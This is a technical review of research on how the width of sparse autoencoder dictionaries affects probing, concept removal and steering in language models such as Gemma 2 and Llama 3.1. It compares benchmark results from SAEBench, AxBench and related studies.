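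With 35 tasks of 1,000 test examples each, randomness in the examples would shift an average score near 0.75 by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so it could hide only small differences. But all 35 tasks come from five datasets, so they cover fewer independent concepts than their number implies. For example, several involve identifying professions in the same collection of biographies, and a dictionary that happens to represent professions well would score higher on all of them.

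### Comparisons from 2026

A more recent paper extends the comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to much wider dictionaries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* measures single-latent accuracy on 113 tasks as width grows from 16,384 to 524,288. Accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points both for BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the largest values across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token separately, and for Matryoshka SAEs, which make nested smaller parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. The paper's new method, BeFOND, improved by 1.8 points, from 0.771 to 0.789.

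BeFOND estimates which latents are present without a trained encoder. It revises its estimate over several rounds, ten in these tests, and latents that account for the same part of the activation suppress one another. Its learning rule is also designed to keep rare latents from learning more slowly than common ones. At the largest width, it beat the Matryoshka SAE by 1.5 points, while repeated runs of either method differed by only about 0.2, so the advantage on these tasks is real but small. With five latents per probe, the methods' scores were closer, and their order changed with width when probes were scored by AUC or F1 instead of accuracy.

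The SAEs in this comparison were each trained on only 50 million tokens, which is about 3,000 tokens per latent at the smallest width and 95 at the largest. The lack of data probably isn't the main reason for the small gains from width, though it may have held back the wide SAEs. Google trained Gemma Scope's 524,288-latent SAE on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many, and it scored 0.7735, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE's 0.774.

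These small changes are evidence against steady splitting. If every latent split in two each time the width doubled, then after five doublings a latent that once fired on every case of its concept would fire on only one in 32, and its score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.52. The measured average rose slightly instead. New latents may have made up for some losses, but the latents that best match these concepts can't have been splitting at anything like that rate. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues saw in embedding models, where wider SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added narrow ones.

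The typical latent becomes narrower in a wider SAE. Lieberum and colleagues plotted how often latents activate in SAEs with $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ latents, and most of the distribution moved towards lower frequencies as width grew. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because the average frequency equals L0 divided by width. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that latents in wider SAEs also respond less reliably to text similar to the examples that activate them. This held for every type of SAE tested on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. A latent chosen by its description is therefore likely to miss more cases in a wider dictionary. But a probe trained on labelled examples can search the whole dictionary for the best latent, which may stay broad even as the typical latent narrows.

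Two other recent comparisons provide less evidence about width. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 32,000 latents for a new type of SAE. Doubling the width didn't change the best number of active latents, which was 320 on a large set of probing tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests dictionaries with 4, 8 and 16 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. But L0 also rises, from about 32 to 64 to 128, so any change in score could come from width or L0.

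Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measured how SAE width affects a different kind of classifier, a model fine-tuned on generated examples. They use an SAE to find latents that are relevant to a task but never active in the existing training data. A language model then writes examples that activate those latents, and they fine-tune the classifier on these examples. For detecting toxic text, they varied the SAE from $2^{14}$ to $2^{17}$ latents and kept 20 active. The score, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, rose from 59.74 to 62.67, with little gain after $2^{16}$.

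This is a modest benefit from an eightfold increase in width. It doesn't show that wider dictionaries contain better detectors, because the final classifier is the fine-tuned model, which doesn't use the latents to make its decisions. A wider SAE may help here because it gives a more detailed list of what the training data lacks. Splitting "asking how to steal" into several kinds of theft could even be useful here, because each kind would lead to new training examples.

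### Why the results differ

| Study | Model and layer | Tasks | Latents per probe | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 61 | 1 | Generally better |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 8 | 1 and 50 | Depends on the dataset |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 113 | Average over many values | Very slightly worse |
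| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, early layers | 35 | A few | Worse |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, later layers | 35 | A few | Mixed |
| *Natural gradient flow* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 113 | 1 | Better by 0.6 to 1.8 points |

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things, such as results for early layers or averages over many values of $k$. Differences in L0 probably also contribute, since L0 often has a larger effect than width and not all the studies held it fixed.

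The studies also differ in which tokens the probe uses. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, by which point the model has read the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues averaged each latent over all the tokens, which can hide splitting. Suppose five latents share the concept of French, and each French word activates one of them at random. Any one latent activates on a fifth of French words, so it scores 0.6 on single words. In a text of ten French words, it activates at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$, so it can score about 0.95 on whole texts.

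Pooling over tokens doesn't help when latents are split by the subject of the text. If one latent covers French recipes and another covers French law, even a long recipe may activate only the first. Pooling can help with some other kinds of splitting, so a user who flags whole documents may never notice them, even though they would matter a great deal for flagging individual words.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that pooling across tokens can make SAE probes look better than they are. When they used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6% in a sample of 60 datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the team also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens.

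The benefit of width may depend most on the choice of tasks. Most benchmark tasks are about fairly common concepts, such as languages, professions and news topics, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents may already have suitable latents for these. Widening the dictionary could still split those latents, but would then add few missing concepts. Templeton and colleagues found the clearest gains from width among rare concepts, such as uncommon chemical elements. A benchmark of rare concepts would probably favour wide dictionaries much more.

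Latents unrelated to the intended concept can also score well on some tasks. On three news-topic tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by tracking text length. Another latent helped separate human writing from ChatGPT's, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. If a change in width added or removed a latent like these, the score would change without any change in how well the dictionary represents the concept.

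Wrong labels can also hide a good latent. In the dictionary with about 1 million latents, one latent responds to ungrammatical text and has an AUC of 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences that really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 examples, the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the examples with disputed labels, the latent did better than both a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression. So very wide dictionaries can still contain single latents for broad, abstract concepts.

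A high score can also hide how narrow a latent is. One of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent in the dictionary of about 131,000 latents does this with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't activate at all on the French phrase. They ran the translated test only at this width, so we still don't know whether a narrower dictionary would have had a latent that worked in both languages.

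## Whether wider dictionaries make a concept easier to remove

A probe can work with only some of the latents that carry a concept, but removing the concept requires ablating all of them, so splitting and absorption should hinder removal more than they hinder probing. A wider dictionary also reconstructs more of the activation, though, which helps because ablating latents can't remove what the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

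Most of the evidence comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven training methods, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from either layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Unless stated otherwise, the results here are for the six training methods that produce an ordinary flat dictionary. The seventh produces Matryoshka SAEs, which respond to width differently.

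### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, devised the suite's main removal test, spurious correlation removal (SCR). It measures whether ablating a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading signal:

1. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and keep only the male professors and the female nurses.
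2. Train a linear classifier for profession on the language model's activations. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these biographies, so the classifier learns to use both.
3. Train a second probe to detect gender, and rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to it.
4. Set the top $N$ latents to zero and test the profession classifier on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses.

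The ranking in step 3 uses an attribution score for each latent:

$$I_i = (d_i\cdot p)\,(\bar a_i^{\,+}-\bar a_i^{\,-})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the gender probe's weight vector, so the first factor is how much the latent changes the probe's output when it is active. The second factor is the latent's mean activation on one gender minus its mean on the other. A latent with the same mean activation on both genders therefore gets a score of zero, whatever its decoder direction.

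The final score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The test automates SHIFT, an earlier method in which a person reads the latents and decides which to remove. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports that these accuracies were 63%, 88.5% and 93% in the original SHIFT experiment, on the small model Pythia 70M. They would give a score of $25.5/30 = 0.85$. That experiment removed 55 latents from SAEs at many places in the model, whereas SAEBench uses one SAE at a time.

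SAEBench repeats the procedure for four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the products, the misleading signal is the sentiment of the review. After ablation, Karvonen and colleagues typically add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen latents change. Any part of the gender signal in that error remains, which should favour wide SAEs because their errors are smaller.

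### Four related tests

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no misleading signal. It takes five related classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and trains a yes-or-no probe for each. It then ablates the top $N$ latents for one class and compares the damage:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean accuracy lost by the class's own probe} - \text{mean accuracy lost by the others}$$

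Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, reports the drop in accuracy for both the intended probe and the others. Ablating 20 latents lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the others' by 1, while ablating 500 lowers them by 41 and 2 points. The latents are therefore quite specific to their class, but each class is spread over so many latents that ablating 20 removes only a small part of it.

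RAVEL tests whether a user can change one fact about something without changing others. A learned mask chooses which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same. Unlike SCR, RAVEL changes facts instead of deleting them and doesn't fix the number of latents in advance.

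The unlearning test tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge. It finds latents that are active on biology texts but rare on Wikipedia, and clamps 10 or 20 of them to negative values whenever they activate. It tries 16 settings for each SAE and, among those that leave at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, selects the one with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions.

SAEBench's absorption test also uses first letters, but unlike the original test it counts partial absorption. On a word where the main latents for a letter fall short, the score is

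$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{\text{main}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}$$

where $p$ is now the probe direction for the letter. If the latent for "short" supplies 3 units of the "starts with S" direction and the general S latent supplies 1, the score is 0.75. The published settings count every other active latent with a positive contribution as absorbing, however small the contribution, so some of the score probably comes from incidental overlap.

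### Scores by width

In SAEBench, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved with width for every training method. Absorption got worse in all six ordinary kinds of SAE, and SCR with 20 ablated latents fell for most of them. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends in the Gemma Scope SAEs for both models, at widths up to 1 million latents. TPP also fell in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

They published these comparisons as charts. Exact scores for two widths come from Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that ran the tests five times each on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, both from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A higher score is better:

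| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 | SCR, 65,000 | TPP, 16,000 | TPP, 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

The narrower SAE removes the misleading signal much better when up to 50 latents are removed. With 10, the gap in SCR score is 0.113, while Chanin estimates that a single run of each SAE can reliably show differences only down to about 0.03. The wider SAE scores slightly higher with 100 and 500, but those gaps are within the noise. SCR scores eventually fall as more latents are removed, presumably because the later ones also carry information about profession. On TPP, the narrower SAE scores higher at every budget, although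 at the smallest budgets both scores are too close to zero for the gap to mean much.

The two SAEs have only roughly similar sparsity. Neuronpedia lists an average L0 of 72 for the wider one and about 80 for the narrower, but Chanin measured about 125 for the narrower one.

The other two measures moved slightly in the opposite direction. The RAVEL score rose from 0.696 to 0.706 and the automated interpretability score rose from 0.820 to 0.839, both by more than the variation between runs. In the interpretability test, a language model uses a description of a latent to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Only four normally do, so answering "none" every time would score about 0.71. A latent that responds to something narrow may also be easier to describe, so this score can improve while the dictionary gets worse at isolating broad concepts.

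The unlearning test shows little about the effect of width. At the latest layer tested in each model, scores were close to zero at every width. Even at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the narrower SAE in the table scored only 0.08. That model also did well enough on only one of the available question sets for unlearning to be measured.

SAEBench provides some evidence that wider dictionaries have more absorption. In its first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other kinds. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier ReLU SAEs showed less absorption because many of their latents were dead. The dead latents made those dictionaries narrower in effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the retraining changed other things as well.

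### Whether wide dictionaries only need a larger budget

One objection to the SCR result is that the wide SAE might do just as well if the user ablated more latents. Twenty latents are 0.12% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents, but only 0.03% of one with 65,536. At the same L0, an average latent in the wider dictionary is active a quarter as often, so ablating the same number changes less of the activation.

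Karvonen and colleagues raised this themselves in December 2024. Narrow SAEs were clearly better at low L0 when the number of ablated latents was fixed, which they thought unsurprising for the reason above. They then scored TopK SAEs of different widths, using whichever of 10, 50, 100 or 500 ablated latents worked best for each. They saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs even when a larger budget was allowed, though this doesn't show that wider SAEs were worse.

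In the 2025 paper, Karvonen and colleagues argue that ablating a smaller share of the latents can't explain the decline, because ordinary SAEs still got worse with width when they varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. But this doesn't rule out that explanation, because they always ablated the same number of latents at both widths, so the share was always four times smaller in the wider SAE. The chart's caption also lists ReLU SAEs, which are ordinary SAEs, among those that improved with width, so the decline isn't universal even when the number of ablated latents is equal.

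Chanin's scores allow a fairer test. Five latents from the narrower SAE and 20 from the wider one are exactly the same share. The SCR scores are 0.215 and 0.263, so the wider SAE is ahead, and it is also ahead on TPP, by 0.045 to 0.022. The other available pairs give the wider SAE a slightly larger share, five times the latents for four times the width:

| Latents ablated (16,000, then 65,000) | SCR, 16,000 | SCR, 65,000 |
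|---|---|---|
| 2, then 10 | 0.132 | 0.174 |
| 10, then 50 | 0.287 | 0.349 |
| 20, then 100 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| 100, then 500 | 0.347 | 0.351 |

The wider SAE never does worse at the matching budgets tested, so the smaller share is enough to account for the gap at small budgets in this pair of SAEs. The narrower SAE peaks at 0.410 with 50 latents, while the wider SAE's best measured score is 0.364. It is unclear whether the smaller share also accounts for this difference, because the audit didn't test the wider SAE at the matching budget of 200 latents.

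However, the objection relies on something like feature splitting, so it doesn't rule feature splitting out. If each dictionary had one latent for gender, ablating that latent would remove gender from both, however many other latents they had. The share of latents ablated matters only when the concept is spread over more latents in the wider dictionary.

The scores also give a rough idea of how much further a concept spreads in the wider dictionary. Suppose $m$ latents divide the gender signal equally and ablating $N$ of them recovers a fraction $N/m$ of the lost accuracy. If widening the dictionary fourfold split each of these latents in four, the user would need to ablate four times as many to get the same score. Interpolation between the measured budgets gives a ratio of roughly three: the wider SAE needs about 6 latents to match the narrower one's score with 2, about 14 to match 5, and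 about 26 to match 10. For TPP, the ratio is closer to 1.6 at budgets of 10 to 100. The concepts in these tests seem to spread across more latents as the dictionary widens, but by a smaller factor than the dictionary grows.

RAVEL fits this account. Its mask can use as many latents as help, and its score didn't fall with width.

The right comparison depends on who chooses the latents. In SHIFT, a person has to read each one, so 14 latents take nearly three times as long as 5, and dictionaries should be compared at equal numbers of latents. A program that already has labelled examples can ablate 100 latents as easily as 20, so the number matters less. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 in their main results because a person could reasonably inspect that many.

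### How far to trust the tests

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all, partly because the scores can fall as an SAE trains, as though it were getting worse. In four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, the scores with 500 ablated latents fell during training. With 10 ablated latents, SCR still fell in two of the four, by 0.033 and 0.065 per billion tokens.

This matters for the table above because Google trained the 65,000-latent SAE on about 4 billion more tokens than the 16,000-latent one. If the fall continued at those rates, the extra training alone could account for the whole gap of 0.113. The fall probably slows down, and Chanin didn't measure it in Gemma Scope's kind of SAE, but some of the apparent effect of width may come from the longer training. Absorption also increases with training.

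SAEBench's own SAEs don't have this problem, since they all trained on the same 500 million tokens. But that is about 122,000 tokens per latent at the smallest width and 7,600 at the largest, so the wide SAEs may be less fully trained. If scores on these tests get worse with training, this should, if anything, have raised the wide SAEs' scores relative to the narrow ones. SCR falls with width for most ordinary SAEs in both collections, so training data is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

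Chanin also checked the tests against a known answer, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. For 35 SAEs trained on them, the audit compared each test's ranking with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking and −1 the reverse:

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
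| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR is informative with 10 ablated latents but misleading with 500, so the narrow SAE's lead when few latents are ablated is better evidence than the wide SAE's recovery when many are. Even with 10 latents, though, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. All 35 had the same width, so the audit doesn't show whether SCR can fairly compare SAEs of different widths.

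The tests cover few concepts. SCR removes only gender and sentiment, TPP uses ten classes from the same two collections of text, and RAVEL uses a few facts about cities and Nobel laureates. The scores that depend on labelled concepts followed substantially different patterns on Pythia 160M than on Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions, demographics and spelling only weakly, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. The effect of width on removal could change again in a model much larger than Gemma 2 9B.

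Gender may also be an unusual concept to remove, because much of the gender information in the biographies comes from single words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". *SHIFT relies on token level features* reports that deleting these words from the training texts produced an unbiased classifier with 93.7% accuracy, without any SAE. In the original SHIFT experiment, removing 10 latents from the SAE on the model's input embeddings, which represent tokens before the model processes any context, raised accuracy from 63% to 85.6%. Removing the other 45 latents, from later in the model, raised it to 84%.

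This could make width look more harmful than it is for other concepts. Very common words can split into many latents, as "the" did in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues. If "she" also splits by the subject of the text, a wide dictionary would need many latents to cover gender. A concept that depends on a whole passage might not split this way. The post suggests testing such concepts, for example by removing sycophancy from a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, while keeping its ability to recognise correct answers.

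## Whether wider dictionaries give better steering

Researchers have studied the effect of width on steering much less than its effect on probing or removal. Most steering studies use one width for each language model, so they show how well SAEs of that width can steer but not whether wider or narrower ones would do better.

Steering needs only one good direction, so absorption doesn't harm it in the same way it harms removal. In the derivation by Chanin and colleagues, the general latent keeps its decoder direction, so adding that direction works as well as before absorption. Clamping does become slightly uneven. If a user clamps the "starts with S" latent to 5, "short" gets 6 units of that latent's direction, because the latent for "short" already supplies one, while other S words get 5.

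### What width could change

A user who wants a general concept may find only a specific latent in a wide dictionary. Suppose the latent's direction is the normalised sum of a general direction $g$ and an unrelated detail $u$, where $g$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length 1:

$$d = \frac{g+u}{\sqrt2}$$

Adding $\alpha d$ moves the activation by $\alpha/\sqrt2$ along both $g$ and $u$. Half the squared length of the change is therefore off target at any strength. Moving one unit along $g$ requires $\alpha=\sqrt2$, which also moves the activation one unit along $u$. With $m$ unrelated details of the same size, only $1/(m+1)$ of the squared length is on target. In the toy dictionary at the start of this report, the French cooking latent has the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so using it to add 3 units of French also adds 4 units of cooking.

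Adding several specific latents together dilutes the details. Suppose $r$ latents share the direction $g$ and each has its own detail $u_j$, with all the details perpendicular to $g$ and to each other. The sum of their directions is $(r\,g+\sum_j u_j)/\sqrt2$, and the share of its squared length that lies along $g$ is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2+r} = \frac{r}{r+1}$$

Three latents bring the share to 75% and nine bring it to 90%. Splitting therefore does the most harm to a user who steers with a single latent, but it can help one who wants a specific concept. For example, the French cooking latent works better for French recipes than a general French latent.

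Some evidence suggests that wider dictionaries contain cleaner directions. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) builds steering vectors for Gemma 2 models from latents that differ between paired prompts, and reports that larger SAEs make these vectors more monosemantic, meaning closer to representing one thing each. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each latent by how similar the images that activate it are, using SAEs with 1 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The best latents' scores rose as the dictionary widened, but the average score stayed about the same.

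The user still has to find the latents that steer well, and a wider dictionary has more latents to check. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a test for whether a latent can steer, which takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU. At that speed, testing a whole dictionary would take about 27 hours with 16,384 latents, 9 days with 131,072 and 73 days with 1,048,576. In practice, a user would first shortlist latents by their descriptions, but this works only if the descriptions reliably indicate how the latents affect the output.

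When a user steers by adding a decoder direction to an activation, the dictionary's width can change the side effects only by changing that direction. The language model receives only the added vector, so the other latents have no effect, however many there are and however close their directions are to the one added.

Some steering methods also use the rest of the dictionary. Arad and colleagues change one latent's value and pass the SAE's whole reconstruction to the next layer, which discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. A wider SAE loses less, and could seem to steer better for that reason alone. The form of clamping given earlier avoids this problem because it keeps the reconstruction error.

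### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet and provided early evidence that latents from very wide SAEs can change a large model's behaviour. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent came from a dictionary of 34 million latents, and their programming-error latent came from one of 1 million. Steering with each had clear effects that matched what activated it, so at least some latents remain usable at these widths.

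But Templeton and colleagues chose these latents as illustrations and didn't steer towards the same concept with dictionaries of different widths. The Golden Gate Bridge is also a very specific concept, so a specific latent is what a user wants. The example is therefore weak evidence about steering towards a broad concept, such as honesty or formal writing, that a dictionary may have split into several latents.

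### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark to compare steering methods directly, and found that simple methods beat SAEs. The steered model receives an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the target concept. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

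$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a method can't succeed by forcing the concept into every answer at the expense of the other two ratings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered a model with a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. When they steered with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 overall.

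The table gives scores on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows come from later work by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
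| SAE latent, filtered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights on examples of the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns from labelled examples to detect a concept and steer towards it. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. Even this simple method beat the SAE latents at both layers.

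These results can't show whether width was responsible, because Wu and colleagues changed the width and the language model together. They used SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and about 131,000 on Gemma 2 9B.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because the benchmark steered with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by reading the texts that activate it, but a latent can detect a concept reliably and still have little effect on what the model writes. For example, one latent at layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Steering with it has no visible effect until the strength is so high that the model repeats "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent for hair at layer 22, by contrast, produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

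To tell such latents apart, they project a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and take the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then steer strongly with the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of those tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and probability $p$, its weighted probability is

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

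The latent's output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A high score means steering makes the model produce the tokens the latent's direction points to.

They computed this score for 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents. High output scores appeared mostly in the last third of each model. Requiring a score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average number of target tokens in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. This test is partly circular, because the same 20 target tokens define both the score and success. AxBench is a better check because its judge scores text for the concept rather than for particular tokens.

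Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised Arad and colleagues' average AxBench score by 86% at layer 20, to 0.546, and by 21% at layer 31, to 0.470. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare these results with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already higher than those, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' score was present before filtering.

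The filtered average covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all of them. A user whose concept fails the filter has no latent to steer with. A wider dictionary could help, since it may have other latents for the same concept, one of which might pass. Arad and colleagues didn't test this. Their AxBench experiment took its pairs of concepts and latents from the benchmark, so it presumably used the wider SAEs of about 131,000 latents, but it didn't compare them with narrower ones.

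### Giving latents better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that wrong labels could make steering with a latent seem to fail even when it has a strong and consistent effect. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the latents, which language models had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled latents with the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They counted a latent as positive for a post when it activated on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, then matched latents to tags using a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. After dropping tags with too few posts and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

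They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent and tested it on held-out instructions. Latents matched to tags from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. When they repeated the test with 100 random latents and the Neuronpedia labels, the scores were low, much as Wu and colleagues had found.

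The paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. On these latents, they beat difference in means but not prompting, the simplest baseline. Prompting also scored better with the new labels than with the Neuronpedia descriptions, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier for a model to interpret. Steering put the concept into the answer nearly as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap was in instruction following and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

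This is good evidence that an SAE with 131,000 latents contains some that steer well. It is weaker evidence about whether such an SAE has a good latent for a concept the user has in mind, because the procedure starts from the dictionary and keeps its best matches. Width could matter a great deal for finding one, since a wider dictionary may have good latents for more of the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen found that varying sparsity made little difference, but they didn't vary width. Running the same procedure on Gemma Scope's narrower SAEs would test the effect of width.

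Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores rise with SAE width. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, interpretability and steering performance are somewhat correlated, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. The small improvements in interpretability from greater width are therefore a weak reason to expect better steering.

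### Llama Scope at two widths

Very few studies change the width while holding the language model and the steering procedure fixed. The most detailed is *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), which uses Llama Scope, a public set of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The study is mainly about whether a latent's side effects can be predicted before anyone steers with it. As a check, Duan repeated the whole experiment with about 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, keeping the model, layers, texts and steering strength the same.

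For each of 300 latents, Duan added the decoder direction at layer 16, on the last token of a passage from Wikipedia, and measured two things. Stability is how consistent the effect is from one passage to another. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the model's output scores on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change, stability is the mean of

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\;\overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

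A stability of 1 means that steering always pushes the output scores along the same line. Collateral is the number of latents whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores. The count covers 1,024 often-active latents in a second SAE, at layer 20.

Duan then predicted these measures from properties of the latent that can be measured without steering, such as how close its direction is to its neighbours, which other latents are active with it, and how strongly its direction affects particular output tokens. The table gives the gain in rank correlation over two simpler predictors, followed by the results of a selection test. In that test, Duan ranked unseen latents by how cleanly they were predicted to steer and compared 25 from the top with 25 from the bottom on new passages.

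| Measure | 32,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over predicting from frequency | 0.451 | 0.420 |
| Gain over predicting from activation strength | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Stability, predicted clean and messy | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.260, 0.222 |
| Collateral, predicted clean and messy | 0.209, 0.281 | 0.248, 0.293 |

Side effects remained predictable in the wider dictionary, though the advantage over the simpler predictors shrank. The larger drop, from 0.386 to 0.266, seems to come mostly from the simpler predictor improving, since the gain over frequency hardly changed. In the selection test, collateral differed clearly between the two groups in the narrower dictionary, but neither collateral nor stability differed significantly in the wider one. A second ranking of latents, based only on their direct effect on output tokens, did find more stable latents in the wider dictionary,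 but not ones with less collateral.

Duan concludes that the practical benefit of selecting latents in advance becomes less stable at the larger width, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in collateral fell from 0.072 to 0.046, which could easily be chance with 25 latents in each group. The difference in stability grew from 0.009 to 0.038.

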